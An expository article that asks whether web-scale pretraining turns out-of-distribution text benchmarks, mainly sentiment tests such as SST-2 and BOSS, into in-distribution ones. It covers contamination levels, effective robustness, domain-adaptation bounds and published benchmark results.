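# Does web-scale pretraining turn out-of-distribution text benchmarks into in-distribution ones?

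## What counts as out-of-distribution once a model has read the web

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. To measure it in text, researchers usually train a model on one kind of text and test it on another, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. This method assumes that the researchers know what the model has seen. That assumption is less safe for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because their developers train them on much of the public web before anyone chooses a particular task. The web contains product reviews, film reviews, court rulings and sometimes the benchmarks themselves.

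### How a classic test works

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text is favourable or unfavourable. Suppose an experimenter collects labelled product reviews from Amazon, sets some aside, and trains a classifier on the rest. She then tests the same classifier on the product reviews she set aside, which gives the in-distribution accuracy, and on sentences from film reviews, which gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% on the product reviews to 80% on the film reviews, researchers usually conclude that some of what the classifier learned about product reviews does not carry over to film reviews.

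The film sentences often come from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. According to *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (2021), SST-2 contains sentences from reviews on the public website rottentomatoes.com, with labels from human annotators, and its test set has 1,821 sentences.

Real experiments look much like this one. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) trained RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, on 1,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on SST-2 and three other collections of film reviews. It also tested every other pairing of the five datasets. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) paired short expert film reviews with long amateur ones, and split restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product category. The BOSS benchmark, which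 Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, was designed to test harder shifts than those. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) still uses the same design but reverses the direction, training on SST-2 film sentences and using product reviews, Yelp reviews, social-media posts and financial news as the OOD tests.

In this literature, a domain is a body of text that shares a source, genre, topic or style. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, acknowledges that the term has no precise definition. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts a web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by both topic and format. Under such a scheme, a film review shares its topic with film gossip and its format with a kettle review. How far film reviews are from product reviews therefore depends partly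 on how domains are defined.

A distribution is the probability with which each pair of text and label occurs. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write P_tr(X, Y) for the training distribution and P_te(X, Y) for the test distribution, where X is the text and Y the label. A test is in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. They add that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so a workable OOD test can differ from the training data only partly.

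Either distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

A shift between datasets can change which texts occur, how labels relate to those texts, or both. Moving from product reviews to film reviews changes the texts, since plots and actors replace batteries and zips. Researchers call this covariate shift if the relation between text and label stays the same. But that relation can change too. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is bad news about software and good news about mascara. Similarly, "predictable" is praise for a battery but criticism of a thriller. This matters for pretraining because a model that reads film reviews without labels learns directly which texts occur, but only indirectly which of them are favourable.

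### Two training sets instead of one

Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set. Film sentences are OOD in one of the 2023 and 2026 experiments above and in-distribution in the other, and both classifications are correct because the experiments start from different training data.

A classifier that starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) has only one training set. Language models are trained in at least two stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, often for one task. In the running example, the product reviews are the fine-tuning data. The film sentences are clearly OOD relative to those reviews, but they may be quite typical of the pretraining corpus.

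Many current tests skip fine-tuning for the task altogether. In in-context learning, the user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the prompt and the model does the task with no change to its weights. Such a model has no fine-tuning set of its own for sentiment; in the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the training set is simply empty. If the prompt contains four labelled product reviews, an experimenter can still call film sentences OOD relative to those four. It is a thin claim. The corpus that shaped the weights is the one that matters, and outsiders often cannot inspect it. (Developers of chat models also fine-tune them on instructions for many tasks, which adds another set to ask about.)

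Experimenters have often not made that comparison. The same review sorted 619 experiments and used the category "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such studies had grown over the preceding five years, and most of them tested a pretrained model directly. The review made a similar assumption. It did not sort tests by whether they differ from the pretraining data, on the ground that tests that don't differ are "very uncommon", but whether that is true for web-scale models is in doubt.

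Yu and colleagues point out that a model may have met portions of the test data during pretraining, or that the test distribution may lie close to the pretraining distribution even if the two share no items. In either case, they argue, the measured drop in accuracy may reflect the shift to the test data from the fine-tuning and pretraining data combined, rather than from the fine-tuning data alone. In the example, a model that loses only two points between products and films may have learned to judge sentiment in a way that survives a change of domain, or it may have faced little shift because its training already included text about films.

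As support, Yu and colleagues cite findings that linear probing, which freezes a pretrained network and trains only a simple classifier on top, can beat fine-tuning the whole network on a number of OOD tasks, and can even beat some algorithms designed for domain generalisation. They infer that good scores come mainly from better use of the pretrained weights. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the weights help because pretraining covered the test domain or for some more general reason. The remedies they discuss come from image classification and are costly or temporary. One is to train every model from scratch for the test. Another is to take new photographs, which works until someone posts them or similar ones online. They call designing a proper evaluation a fundamental open problem.

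*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) as "blurry" for models trained on web-scale corpora. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4, with single characters as tokens. It then adds typing errors to the test stories. Since the training stories should contain almost no errors, the errors are OOD by construction. This design gives certainty about the training set, but only for a toy model.

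### Item, domain and task exposure

"The model has seen this before" can mean several things, with different consequences for a benchmark score. Suppose SST-2 contained the invented sentence "A sly, tender film that never wastes a scene", labeled "positive". The table lists the levels of exposure a pretraining corpus might provide.

| Level | What the training data contained | In the film-review example |
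|---|---|---|
| Item exposure, with the label | The test text and its answer | A data file that lists the sentence next to "positive" |
| Item exposure, without the label | The test text only | The critic's review, on the page where the sentence first appeared |
| Domain exposure | Other text from the test domain, but not the test items | Thousands of other film reviews |
| Task exposure | Examples of the same task or question format, from any domain | Hotel reviews, each with "positive" or "negative" after it |

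The second row matters most for SST-2 because SST-2's sentences were on a public website before anyone made a dataset of them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of the contents of large corpora, notes that the text of a task with a single input, such as sentiment analysis, may occur in a corpus naturally. A match therefore shows that the model could have read the sentence, but not that the dataset leaked.

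Researchers disagree about whether unlabelled exposure counts as contamination. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) separates "input-and-label contamination", which makes a test set unsuitable for evaluation, from "input contamination", which can still cause problems. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley define contamination as any leak that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. They generally class exposure to text without its label as transductive learning, an older term for training that includes the test inputs but not the answers. They still expect it to raise scores, because it adapts the model to the test domain. For a robustness test, this adaptation matters more than whether the exposure is called contamination, since a model that has read a test sentence has also read at least some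 of its domain. The distinction between labelled and unlabelled text is also less clear for review pages. If a star rating appears beside the critic's text, the model has seen something close to a label, though for the whole review and not the single sentence.

The boundary between item exposure and domain exposure is also unclear. A training item such as "Tender and sly, without one idle scene", marked positive, is a semantic duplicate of the test sentence: it shares few word sequences with it but teaches a model nearly everything needed to classify it. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), some researchers already count a reworded or translated test item as contamination. If semantic duplication is defined broadly enough, every enthusiastic film review duplicates every other, and item exposure can no longer be distinguished from domain exposure.

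The experimenter deliberately exposes the fine-tuned classifier to the task by training it on labelled product reviews, which is accepted practice. A prompted model may have learned the task from the same reviews if they were in its pretraining corpus. Palavalli and colleagues call this skill "prior task understanding" and do not count it as contamination, but they note that it may violate the "zero-shot" assumption that the model has had no training data for the task.

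*DCR* (2025) divides the material differently, grading contamination from text about the task (research papers, Wikipedia entries), through papers that cite the benchmark, to the benchmark's training items and finally its test items with their labels. SST-2's training items are labelled sentences from film reviews, so a model trained on them is exposed to both the domain and the task. Web text also mixes these levels, so a high score on film-review sentences doesn't show which level produced it.

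### Effective robustness

A raw drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of robustness because models that do better on the unshifted test usually do better on the shifted one. A high OOD score may therefore only mean that the model is good in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a correction called effective robustness, which is the accuracy on a shifted test beyond what the model's accuracy on the unshifted test predicts.

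effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The function β is the prediction. To obtain it, researchers take a set of baseline models, record both accuracies for each, and fit a line. The points lie closer to a straight line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the form in general use, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it, is

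β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

where expit reverses the logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

Suppose several simple classifiers, trained only on product reviews, give a line with w = 1 and b = −0.8. A pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same reviews, scores 90% on held-out product reviews and 88% on film sentences. The logit of 0.90 is about 2.2. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 1.4, and expit(1.4) is about 0.80, so the line predicts a score of about 80% on film sentences. The model scored 88%, so its effective robustness is about 8 points.

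If the pretraining data contains many film reviews, the 8 points mix transfer from product reviews with prior exposure to film reviews, in unknown proportions. The line predicts the score of a model that, like the baseline classifiers, was trained only on product reviews. If the pretrained model had also learned from product reviews alone, the 8 points would measure an unusual ability to apply what it learned about sentiment to films.

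Shi and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead, using image classifiers. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with models trained on captioned photographs from a collection called YFCC. With ImageNet as the in-distribution test, the YFCC models generally looked more robust. With held-out YFCC photographs as the in-distribution test, the ranking mostly reversed. Whichever group had training data that did not match the chosen test appeared to have the advantage. Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two in-distribution tests, one for each training set:

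β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

In the invented case, if the pretrained model scores 93% on a held-out sample of reviews from its pretraining corpus, and a new fit over models with varied training data gives w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.4 and b = −0.2, the prediction for films rises to about 87.4% and the effective robustness shrinks from 8 points to 0.6. The real image models showed a similar drop. A group trained on captioned web images from the LAION collection averaged 5.96 points by the one-test measure, with a wide spread, and almost exactly zero by the two-test measure. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the apparent advantage, because *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing only the size of the training set does not change effective robustness on these image benchmarks.

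The remedy is hard to apply to web-scale text. It requires full knowledge of each model's training distribution, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation for models with private data. It also assumes that the two in-distribution tests are close to each other compared with the OOD test. If the pretraining corpus contains many film reviews, a fair in-distribution test for that corpus must include film reviews too, and the film sentences are then no longer an OOD test. Shi and colleagues say their own image tests may likewise be "less OOD" for models with large-scale pretraining than for standard classifiers.

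### Coverage or transfer

One view is that web-scale pretraining largely turns OOD text benchmarks into in-distribution ones. On this view, models do well on film sentences because they have read film reviews, and perhaps those very sentences, and they would lose the advantage on text unlike anything in the corpus. A rival view is that pretraining builds general representations of language that also work on unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues thought diverse pretraining data only partly explained robustness, since BERT, one of their more robust models, had learned from roughly 3 billion tokens, while the older GloVe word vectors had learned from roughly 840 billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that broad pretraining both increases coverage and supplies reusable representations, but that the rule of the task or the style of the prompt can still change after the text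 has become familiar.

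## What theory says about a test domain that is a small part of the training mix

A web corpus mixes many domains, so a model can do well on average across the corpus and still do badly on one of them. This weakens the last step of the coverage view, which reasons that film reviews are somewhere in the corpus, so film sentences are in-distribution, so a model that does well on its corpus should do well on them. That step is fairly safe for a classifier trained on one dataset, because its average error on new items from the same source should be close to its average error on the training items.

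### A bound from the share of the mix

Suppose film reviews make up a share a of the pretraining corpus. A model's average loss on the corpus is then

L_mix = a · L_film + (1 − a) · L_rest

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, so dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side smaller. That leaves a · L_film ≤ L_mix, or

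L_film ≤ L_mix / a

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is never fully predictable. Excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, is therefore more useful, and the same bound applies to it. If a model's excess loss over the whole corpus is 0.05 nats per token, it typically gives the actual next token about 95% of the probability it should. If film reviews are 10% of that corpus, their excess loss is at most 0.5 nats, which lowers the 95% to about 61%. That would be mediocre performance, but the bound is still informative. If film reviews are 0.01% of the corpus, the bound is 500 nats, which is uninformative because even guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats per token. With these numbers, the bound stops being informative when the domain's share falls below roughly half a percent.

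Coverage is therefore a matter of degree, and knowing only that the corpus contains film reviews guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, in which the model's entire shortfall is on film reviews. Real models probably do much better, partly because what they learn from hotel reviews helps with film reviews, but this relies on transfer, which is the matter in dispute. The absolute amount of data also matters. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a share of 0.01% is a billion tokens, about a third of BERT's training data. Experiments on mixing ratios, such as *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), accordingly model the loss on a target domain as a function of model size, total tokens and domain shares.

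*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) shows that the best predictor for a mixture is a weighted combination of the best predictors for the single domains. The bound holds only if this combination is the "best possible predictor" against which excess loss is measured in each context. After a page of film criticism, the combination should be almost the same as a film specialist. After only the words "It was totally predictable", it mixes predictions for text about films with predictions for text about batteries. A model can therefore have no excess loss on the mixture and still do worse than a film specialist on short sentences about films, like those in SST-2.

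A factor of one over the share also appears in *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that may try a problem N times and keep the best attempt. The paper considers success unlikely unless the pretraining data already contain good answers with reasonable probability, and it assumes that they do. In its example, the data distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time. If the model badly underrates a fraction ε of the responses from that distribution, the error is about 10ε. The paper also reports that, on a graph-reasoning task, average loss can keep improving during training while the model's coverage of good answers gets worse.

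### The domain-adaptation bound

The standard result for classifiers comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Apart from a term for estimating the divergence from finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here h is a classifier from H, the set of classifiers the learner could have produced. Its error is ε_T(h) on the target domain, say film reviews, and ε_S(h) on the source domain, say product reviews.

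The second term on the right measures how much the two domains differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of product reviews and some fraction of film reviews. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d_HΔH. It requires no labels, and it excludes differences between the domains that do not affect the output of any classifier in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on both domains that a single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H is good at both, and training on the source cannot be expected to work.

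Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with apparel as the target. They treated λ as negligible because they expected the same positive and negative words to work for every product, and they estimated the distance by training a linear classifier to tell two domains apart. More distant sources did give higher error on apparel. But the bound was useless as a numerical limit on that error, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

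Now let the source be the whole web, with film reviews as a share a of it.

The source error becomes an average over the training mix, with the dilution described above. It also becomes hard to define, because pretraining minimises error in predicting tokens rather than in judging sentiment.

The divergence shrinks only by the factor 1 − a, because the film reviews in the source cancel against those in the target, while the rest of the web differs from the target as much as before. A lemma for training on a weighted mix of source and target data also multiplies λ by this factor. At a share of 10% the divergence falls by a tenth, and at 0.01% by a ten-thousandth. For a large network, the divergence is also likely to be close to its maximum. Such a network can recognise film reviews, so H plausibly contains two classifiers that agree on all other text and disagree on every film review. They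 disagree on 100% of the target and on a share a of the source, which makes the divergence term 1 − a. When a is 0.01%, the bound allows an error of 99.99%.

λ moves the other way. A classifier that recognises the domain can treat "predictable" differently in reviews of batteries and of thrillers, so a richer class H makes it easier for one classifier to serve both. The flexibility that lowers λ raises the divergence.

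A version for several sources is more encouraging because it measures the distance from the target to a weighted combination of sources, which can be much smaller than the distance to any single source. A domain that is absent from the corpus but resembles some combination of its parts can therefore have a better guarantee than one that makes up a tiny part of it and resembles nothing else in it. This counts against equating exposure with being in-distribution.

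Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, consider existing domain-adaptation theory insufficient for pretrained models, partly because some of its distance measures become infinite when source and target barely overlap. They instead assume that adding a small component to the pretrained model, fitted on labelled target examples, is enough to recover the right answers. If more pretraining data makes the necessary component simpler, error falls faster with each added target example. This theory of transfer doesn't require the target domain to be in the corpus, but it assumes that pretraining makes adaptation easier, which is what one would want to explain.

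### Reading the reviews without learning the labels

Both views can agree that a model has read many film reviews without agreeing that this teaches it the benchmark's labels. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give a condition under which it does. They call a classification task "natural" if a simple weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it. Their main example is film-review sentiment, which can be classified by appending "This movie is" to a review and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring". For natural tasks, they prove that classification error is at most the error that remains with perfect next-word probabilities plus a term that grows with the square root of the model's excess loss. Combining this with the mixture bound, cutting a domain's share by a factor of 100 makes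 that term ten times larger.

Predicting the next word does not determine every labelling rule. In the Amazon data above, Ben-David and colleagues counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and discarded reviews with three. Two other benchmarks could keep the three-star reviews and label them in opposite ways. Even a model trained on all those reviews could not determine which convention applies without information from the prompt or fine-tuning data.

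Labels also make up a tiny part of the text that determines a language model's loss. Suppose a corpus consisted entirely of 30-token film sentences, each followed by a one-token label. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token would add up to 1.55 nats over the whole string. Assigning a 50% probability to a label that is certain adds only about 0.69 nats. So even if the test domain were 100% of the training mix, an average excess loss this small would not guarantee that the model is better than chance at the task.

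### What fine-tuning can override

Fine-tuning may replace a correct rule that the model learned in pretraining. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why a fine-tuned model fails on shifted data. One is poor extrapolation to something the fine-tuning data lacked, such as photographs taken at night. The other is bias in the fine-tuning data. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to classify the setting instead of the animal. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with bias.

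They motivate it with a theorem about logistic regression. If fine-tuning starts from weights w_init and uses gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, it ends at

ŵ = w*_ref + (the part of w_init orthogonal to the fine-tuning data)

where w*_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data. Picture a sentiment classifier with one weight per word. If "cinematography" never occurs in the product reviews, fine-tuning never touches its weight, and whatever pretraining left there will count when the classifier meets a film review. "Predictable" does occur in product reviews. If they are varied enough to settle its weight, fine-tuning sets it to suit batteries and nothing remains of what pretraining taught about thrillers.

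In experiments on images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, relative to a line fitted to 78 models trained from scratch. No pretrained model gained more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet. Some gained a lot on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings.

They then built four shifts of known type. In two, the test images contained nothing new. Either a colour tint was correlated with the class in training but not at test, or the class frequencies changed. Pretrained models showed almost no effective robustness to these shifts. They showed substantial gains on the other two, where the test images had tints never seen in training or were upside down. The same pattern appeared when a classifier divided Sketch into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images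 that could not, although only 162 of about 50,900 fell into the first group.

A last experiment looked at hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the whole dataset gave little robustness for rare groups such as blond men. Fine-tuning it on 64 images gave high accuracy and robustness. All 64 showed women, and each real photograph had an edited copy with the other hair colour.

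"Cannot" is slightly too strong for the second half of the rule. When the misleading tint matched the class 90% of the time, pretraining did help somewhat, perhaps because pretrained models generalised better from the few exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this also explains an earlier finding that pretraining helps language models with spurious correlations. The results are for models with all their weights fine-tuned. A prompted model never trains on the biased dataset, so it doesn't pick up that dataset's bias, though it still picks up those of its pretraining corpus.

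For text benchmarks, the rule suggests that pretraining will help most where the test domain has features that the fine-tuning data lack. It doesn't explain where the useful starting weights came from. "Extrapolation" here means going beyond the fine-tuning data, and the largest pretraining set in these experiments had 2 billion captioned images, which very likely include drawings. The gains on Sketch are therefore as consistent with the model having seen drawings in pretraining as with transfer from other kinds of images.

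### Outside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation geometrically. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest convex region that contains all its points; for pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside. Balestriero et al. argue that above about 100 dimensions new points almost never fall inside. One might conclude that every test is OOD, whatever the corpus contained.

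The geometric argument is correct. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training set only if that set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is roughly 11 trillion for d = 100 and 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 200, though the formula is exact only in the limit of large d. Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using the internal features of a pretrained network. With 10 randomly chosen features, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30 features, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs.

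But these were ordinary test sets, which researchers treat as in-distribution. Nearly all of their images lay outside the hull, so OOD cannot mean lying outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when training and test data share a distribution. The corners of a cube, which Balestriero and colleagues use as an example for another purpose, illustrate this. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, so a model trained on 255 of the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube must extrapolate to the last one, even if all the corners were equally likely.

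The implication fails in the other direction too. The average of two photographs lies inside the hull, yet it is a double exposure of a kind that the training set may never contain. In-distribution is a claim about the probabilities with which data occur, and the hull ignores probabilities. (An exact copy of a training item always lies inside, so item exposure is the one kind of exposure that the hull does register.)

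The argument refutes the claim that neural networks succeed only by interpolating in this strict sense, but it has no bearing on whether film sentences are unfamiliar to a model that has read film reviews. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of generalisation and call for better geometric definitions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on the choice of space. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 dimensions to 8 or even 4 with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the compressed space most test images did lie inside the hull. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. He tested only small image classifiers, but if the finding carries over to text, we need to measure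 how close a film sentence lies to the model's training text.

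## Accuracy on shifted text benchmarks, from fine-tuned classifiers to large language models

Pretrained models lose much less accuracy than older models when the test text changes. Coverage and transfer are rival explanations of this gain, so both its size and the tests where it doesn't appear matter. Most published scores come from models released before 2024. These scores show how the gain arose but are a poor guide to how well current systems perform.

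### The first gains

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Others, such as the LSTM, were neural networks that start from word vectors (lists of numbers that each represent a single word). The newest were BERT and its relatives, in which the whole network was pretrained.

After training on IMDb's long amateur film reviews, the models scored between 83.5% and 94.3% on other IMDb reviews, but between 63.7% and 91.0% on the short expert sentences of SST-2. An LSTM fell from 89.9% to 63.7%, while RoBERTa fell only from 94.3% to 91.0%, so the gap between them grew from about 4 points to about 27.

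The contrast was even larger in semantic similarity, where a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning and its score is the correlation with human ratings, here multiplied by 100. After training on image captions, a model that averaged GloVe word vectors scored 61.2 on other image captions and 6.1 on video captions, while BERT Base scored 91.8 and 89.5. BERT's pretraining corpus was a small fraction of the size of GloVe's, so pretraining on a lot of text was evidently not enough to make a model that stores one vector per word robust to this shift.

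Pretraining didn't help equally with every shift. On this task, RoBERTa's score fell most, from 91.3 to 75.5, when the test data changed from news headlines to a set of sentence pairs that Hendrycks and colleagues also classify as news. News is plentiful on the web, so unfamiliar subject matter probably didn't cause the drop. On Amazon reviews, BERT Base generalized well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

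Larger models did not seem to be more robust. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and the smaller BERT Base lost 4.4. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, both lost 4.3. RoBERTa, which is about as large as BERT Large, lost 2.8 points in the first test and 3.4 in the second. Hendrycks and colleagues credit its larger and more diverse pretraining data, which they describe as one of the largest differences between the two models. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two finished models cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity or other changes in training. It also cannot distinguish coverage from transfer, because a more diverse corpus can teach more general features and is also more likely to contain film reviews.

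### GLUE-X and the human comparison

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which more than 20 models had already outscored the human baseline. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data for eight GLUE tasks and added 15 test sets from other sources. They fine-tuned 19 models and prompted two more. The best fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the original tests and 74.6 on the new ones. Human annotators, given instructions and a few examples from the original data, fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

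The results behind these averages differ widely by task. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large's score fell only from 97.3% on SST-2 to 94.7% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart. The annotators scored 92.4% on those reviews. On linguistic acceptability, where the model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, its score fell from 74.3 to 37.9, on a scale where 0 is chance.

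The new acceptability items come from high-school English exams. One item labelled unacceptable is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The problem is arguably that the answer contradicts itself, which is not quite the same as bad grammar. The labelling rule may therefore have changed along with the text, and a model could read any number of exam papers without learning which rule the benchmark applies. Humans also found this test hard, scoring 59.0.

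GLUE-X supports the earlier finding that size matters less than one might expect. T5-small, with 61 million parameters (adjustable weights), lost 18.6% of its average score, while BERT-large, with 335 million, lost 21.0%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to model architecture, but T5 and BERT also differ in pretraining corpora and training objectives, so exposure could be part of the reason.

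GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the two prompted models, were given one labelled example per class from the original data. GPT-3.5 fell from 78.4 to 66.9, a loss of 11.5 points, compared with 14.6 for ELECTRA-large. Unless its earlier training included the GLUE datasets, GPT-3.5 had almost no GLUE data to generalise from, so its loss is hard to explain as a failure to generalise from GLUE. The new tests may be harder or apply different labelling rules. If so, part of ELECTRA-large's loss has the same cause and does not measure robustness. Alternatively, GPT-3.5's training data may have included more of GLUE than of the new tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues advise caution because they do not know whether the training corpora of these models included the GLUE-X datasets.

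### How BOSS chose harder shifts

Yuan and colleagues objected that earlier benchmarks often paired datasets that were too similar, such as IMDb and SST (the source of SST-2), which both consist of film reviews. They built BOSS by three rules:

1. The training set should be large and diverse, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The test sets should come from different sources and have low semantic similarity to the training set.
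3. Among the remaining candidates, the benchmark should prefer those on which a model fine-tuned on the training set loses the most accuracy.

For the similarity scores, they used the pretrained model SimCSE to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over each dataset, and measured the angle between the averages. A score of 100 means the averages point in the same direction. For sentiment, they fine-tuned a T5-large model on Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate dataset.

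| Test set | Kind of text | Number of labels | Average test length | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.94% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63% |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16% |
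| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90% |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to mislead models | 3 | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38% |

Yuan and colleagues selected SST, SemEval and DynaSent as the shifted tests.

The two film datasets, IMDb and SST, are almost equally far from Amazon by the SimCSE measure, yet the model scores 17.5 points higher on IMDb than on SST, and higher on IMDb than on Amazon itself. The change of subject from products to films therefore cannot by itself explain the low SST score. IMDb reviews are also much longer than SST sentences, and none has the label "neutral", which is often the hardest to assign. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than either film dataset, but the model scores lowest on it, as expected, because people selected or wrote its sentences to fool models.

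The third rule, which selects tests by how much accuracy a model loses, makes this problem worse because it favours ambiguous labels, short texts and deliberate traps as well as unfamiliar domains. The rule makes sense because Yuan and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would remain difficult for some time, but it makes the size of the accuracy drop a poor measure of how unfamiliar the text is.

A more basic limitation is that every distance in the table is measured from the fine-tuning set, not from T5's pretraining corpus, so the distances can't show whether T5 saw similar text in pretraining. SST sentences may be far from Amazon reviews and still resemble thousands of pages in that corpus. GLUE-X has the same limitation, because its measures of word overlap and feature distance also compare each test set with the fine-tuning data.

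BOSS also complicates the use of effective robustness, which compares a model with a line fitted to baseline models. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of tunable weights. For sentiment, accuracy on the shifted tests rose roughly linearly with accuracy on Amazon. For question answering, it rose slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, shifted accuracy first fell and then rose as in-distribution accuracy increased. On one set of disguised toxic comments, it only fell. A logit transformation might straighten a curve that keeps rising, but not one that changes direction, as on ANLI. If the baselines all lie before the turning point, a strong model will appear to have positive effective robustness whatever its pretraining corpus contained.

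### Prompted models on the same tests

Yuan and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned models with prompted ones. Without any examples, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon, below the fine-tuned T5-large's 90.9%, but it did better on all three shifted sentiment tests, with 74.5% against 47.4% on DynaSent, 68.3% against 49.9% on SemEval, and 77.0% against 75.2% on SST. On the four other tasks in BOSS, GPT-3.5-turbo beat the fine-tuned models on only five of the twelve shifted tests, and it lost on all three that involve finding names in text.

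The 27-point gain on DynaSent could come from exposure to DynaSent or similar sentences, or from a more general grasp of sentiment. It may also arise because GPT-3.5-turbo never learned the patterns that T5-large picked up from fine-tuning on Amazon. This would fit Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can replace what a model learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning made T5-large fragile, and the prompted GPT-3.5-turbo looks robust mainly by comparison.

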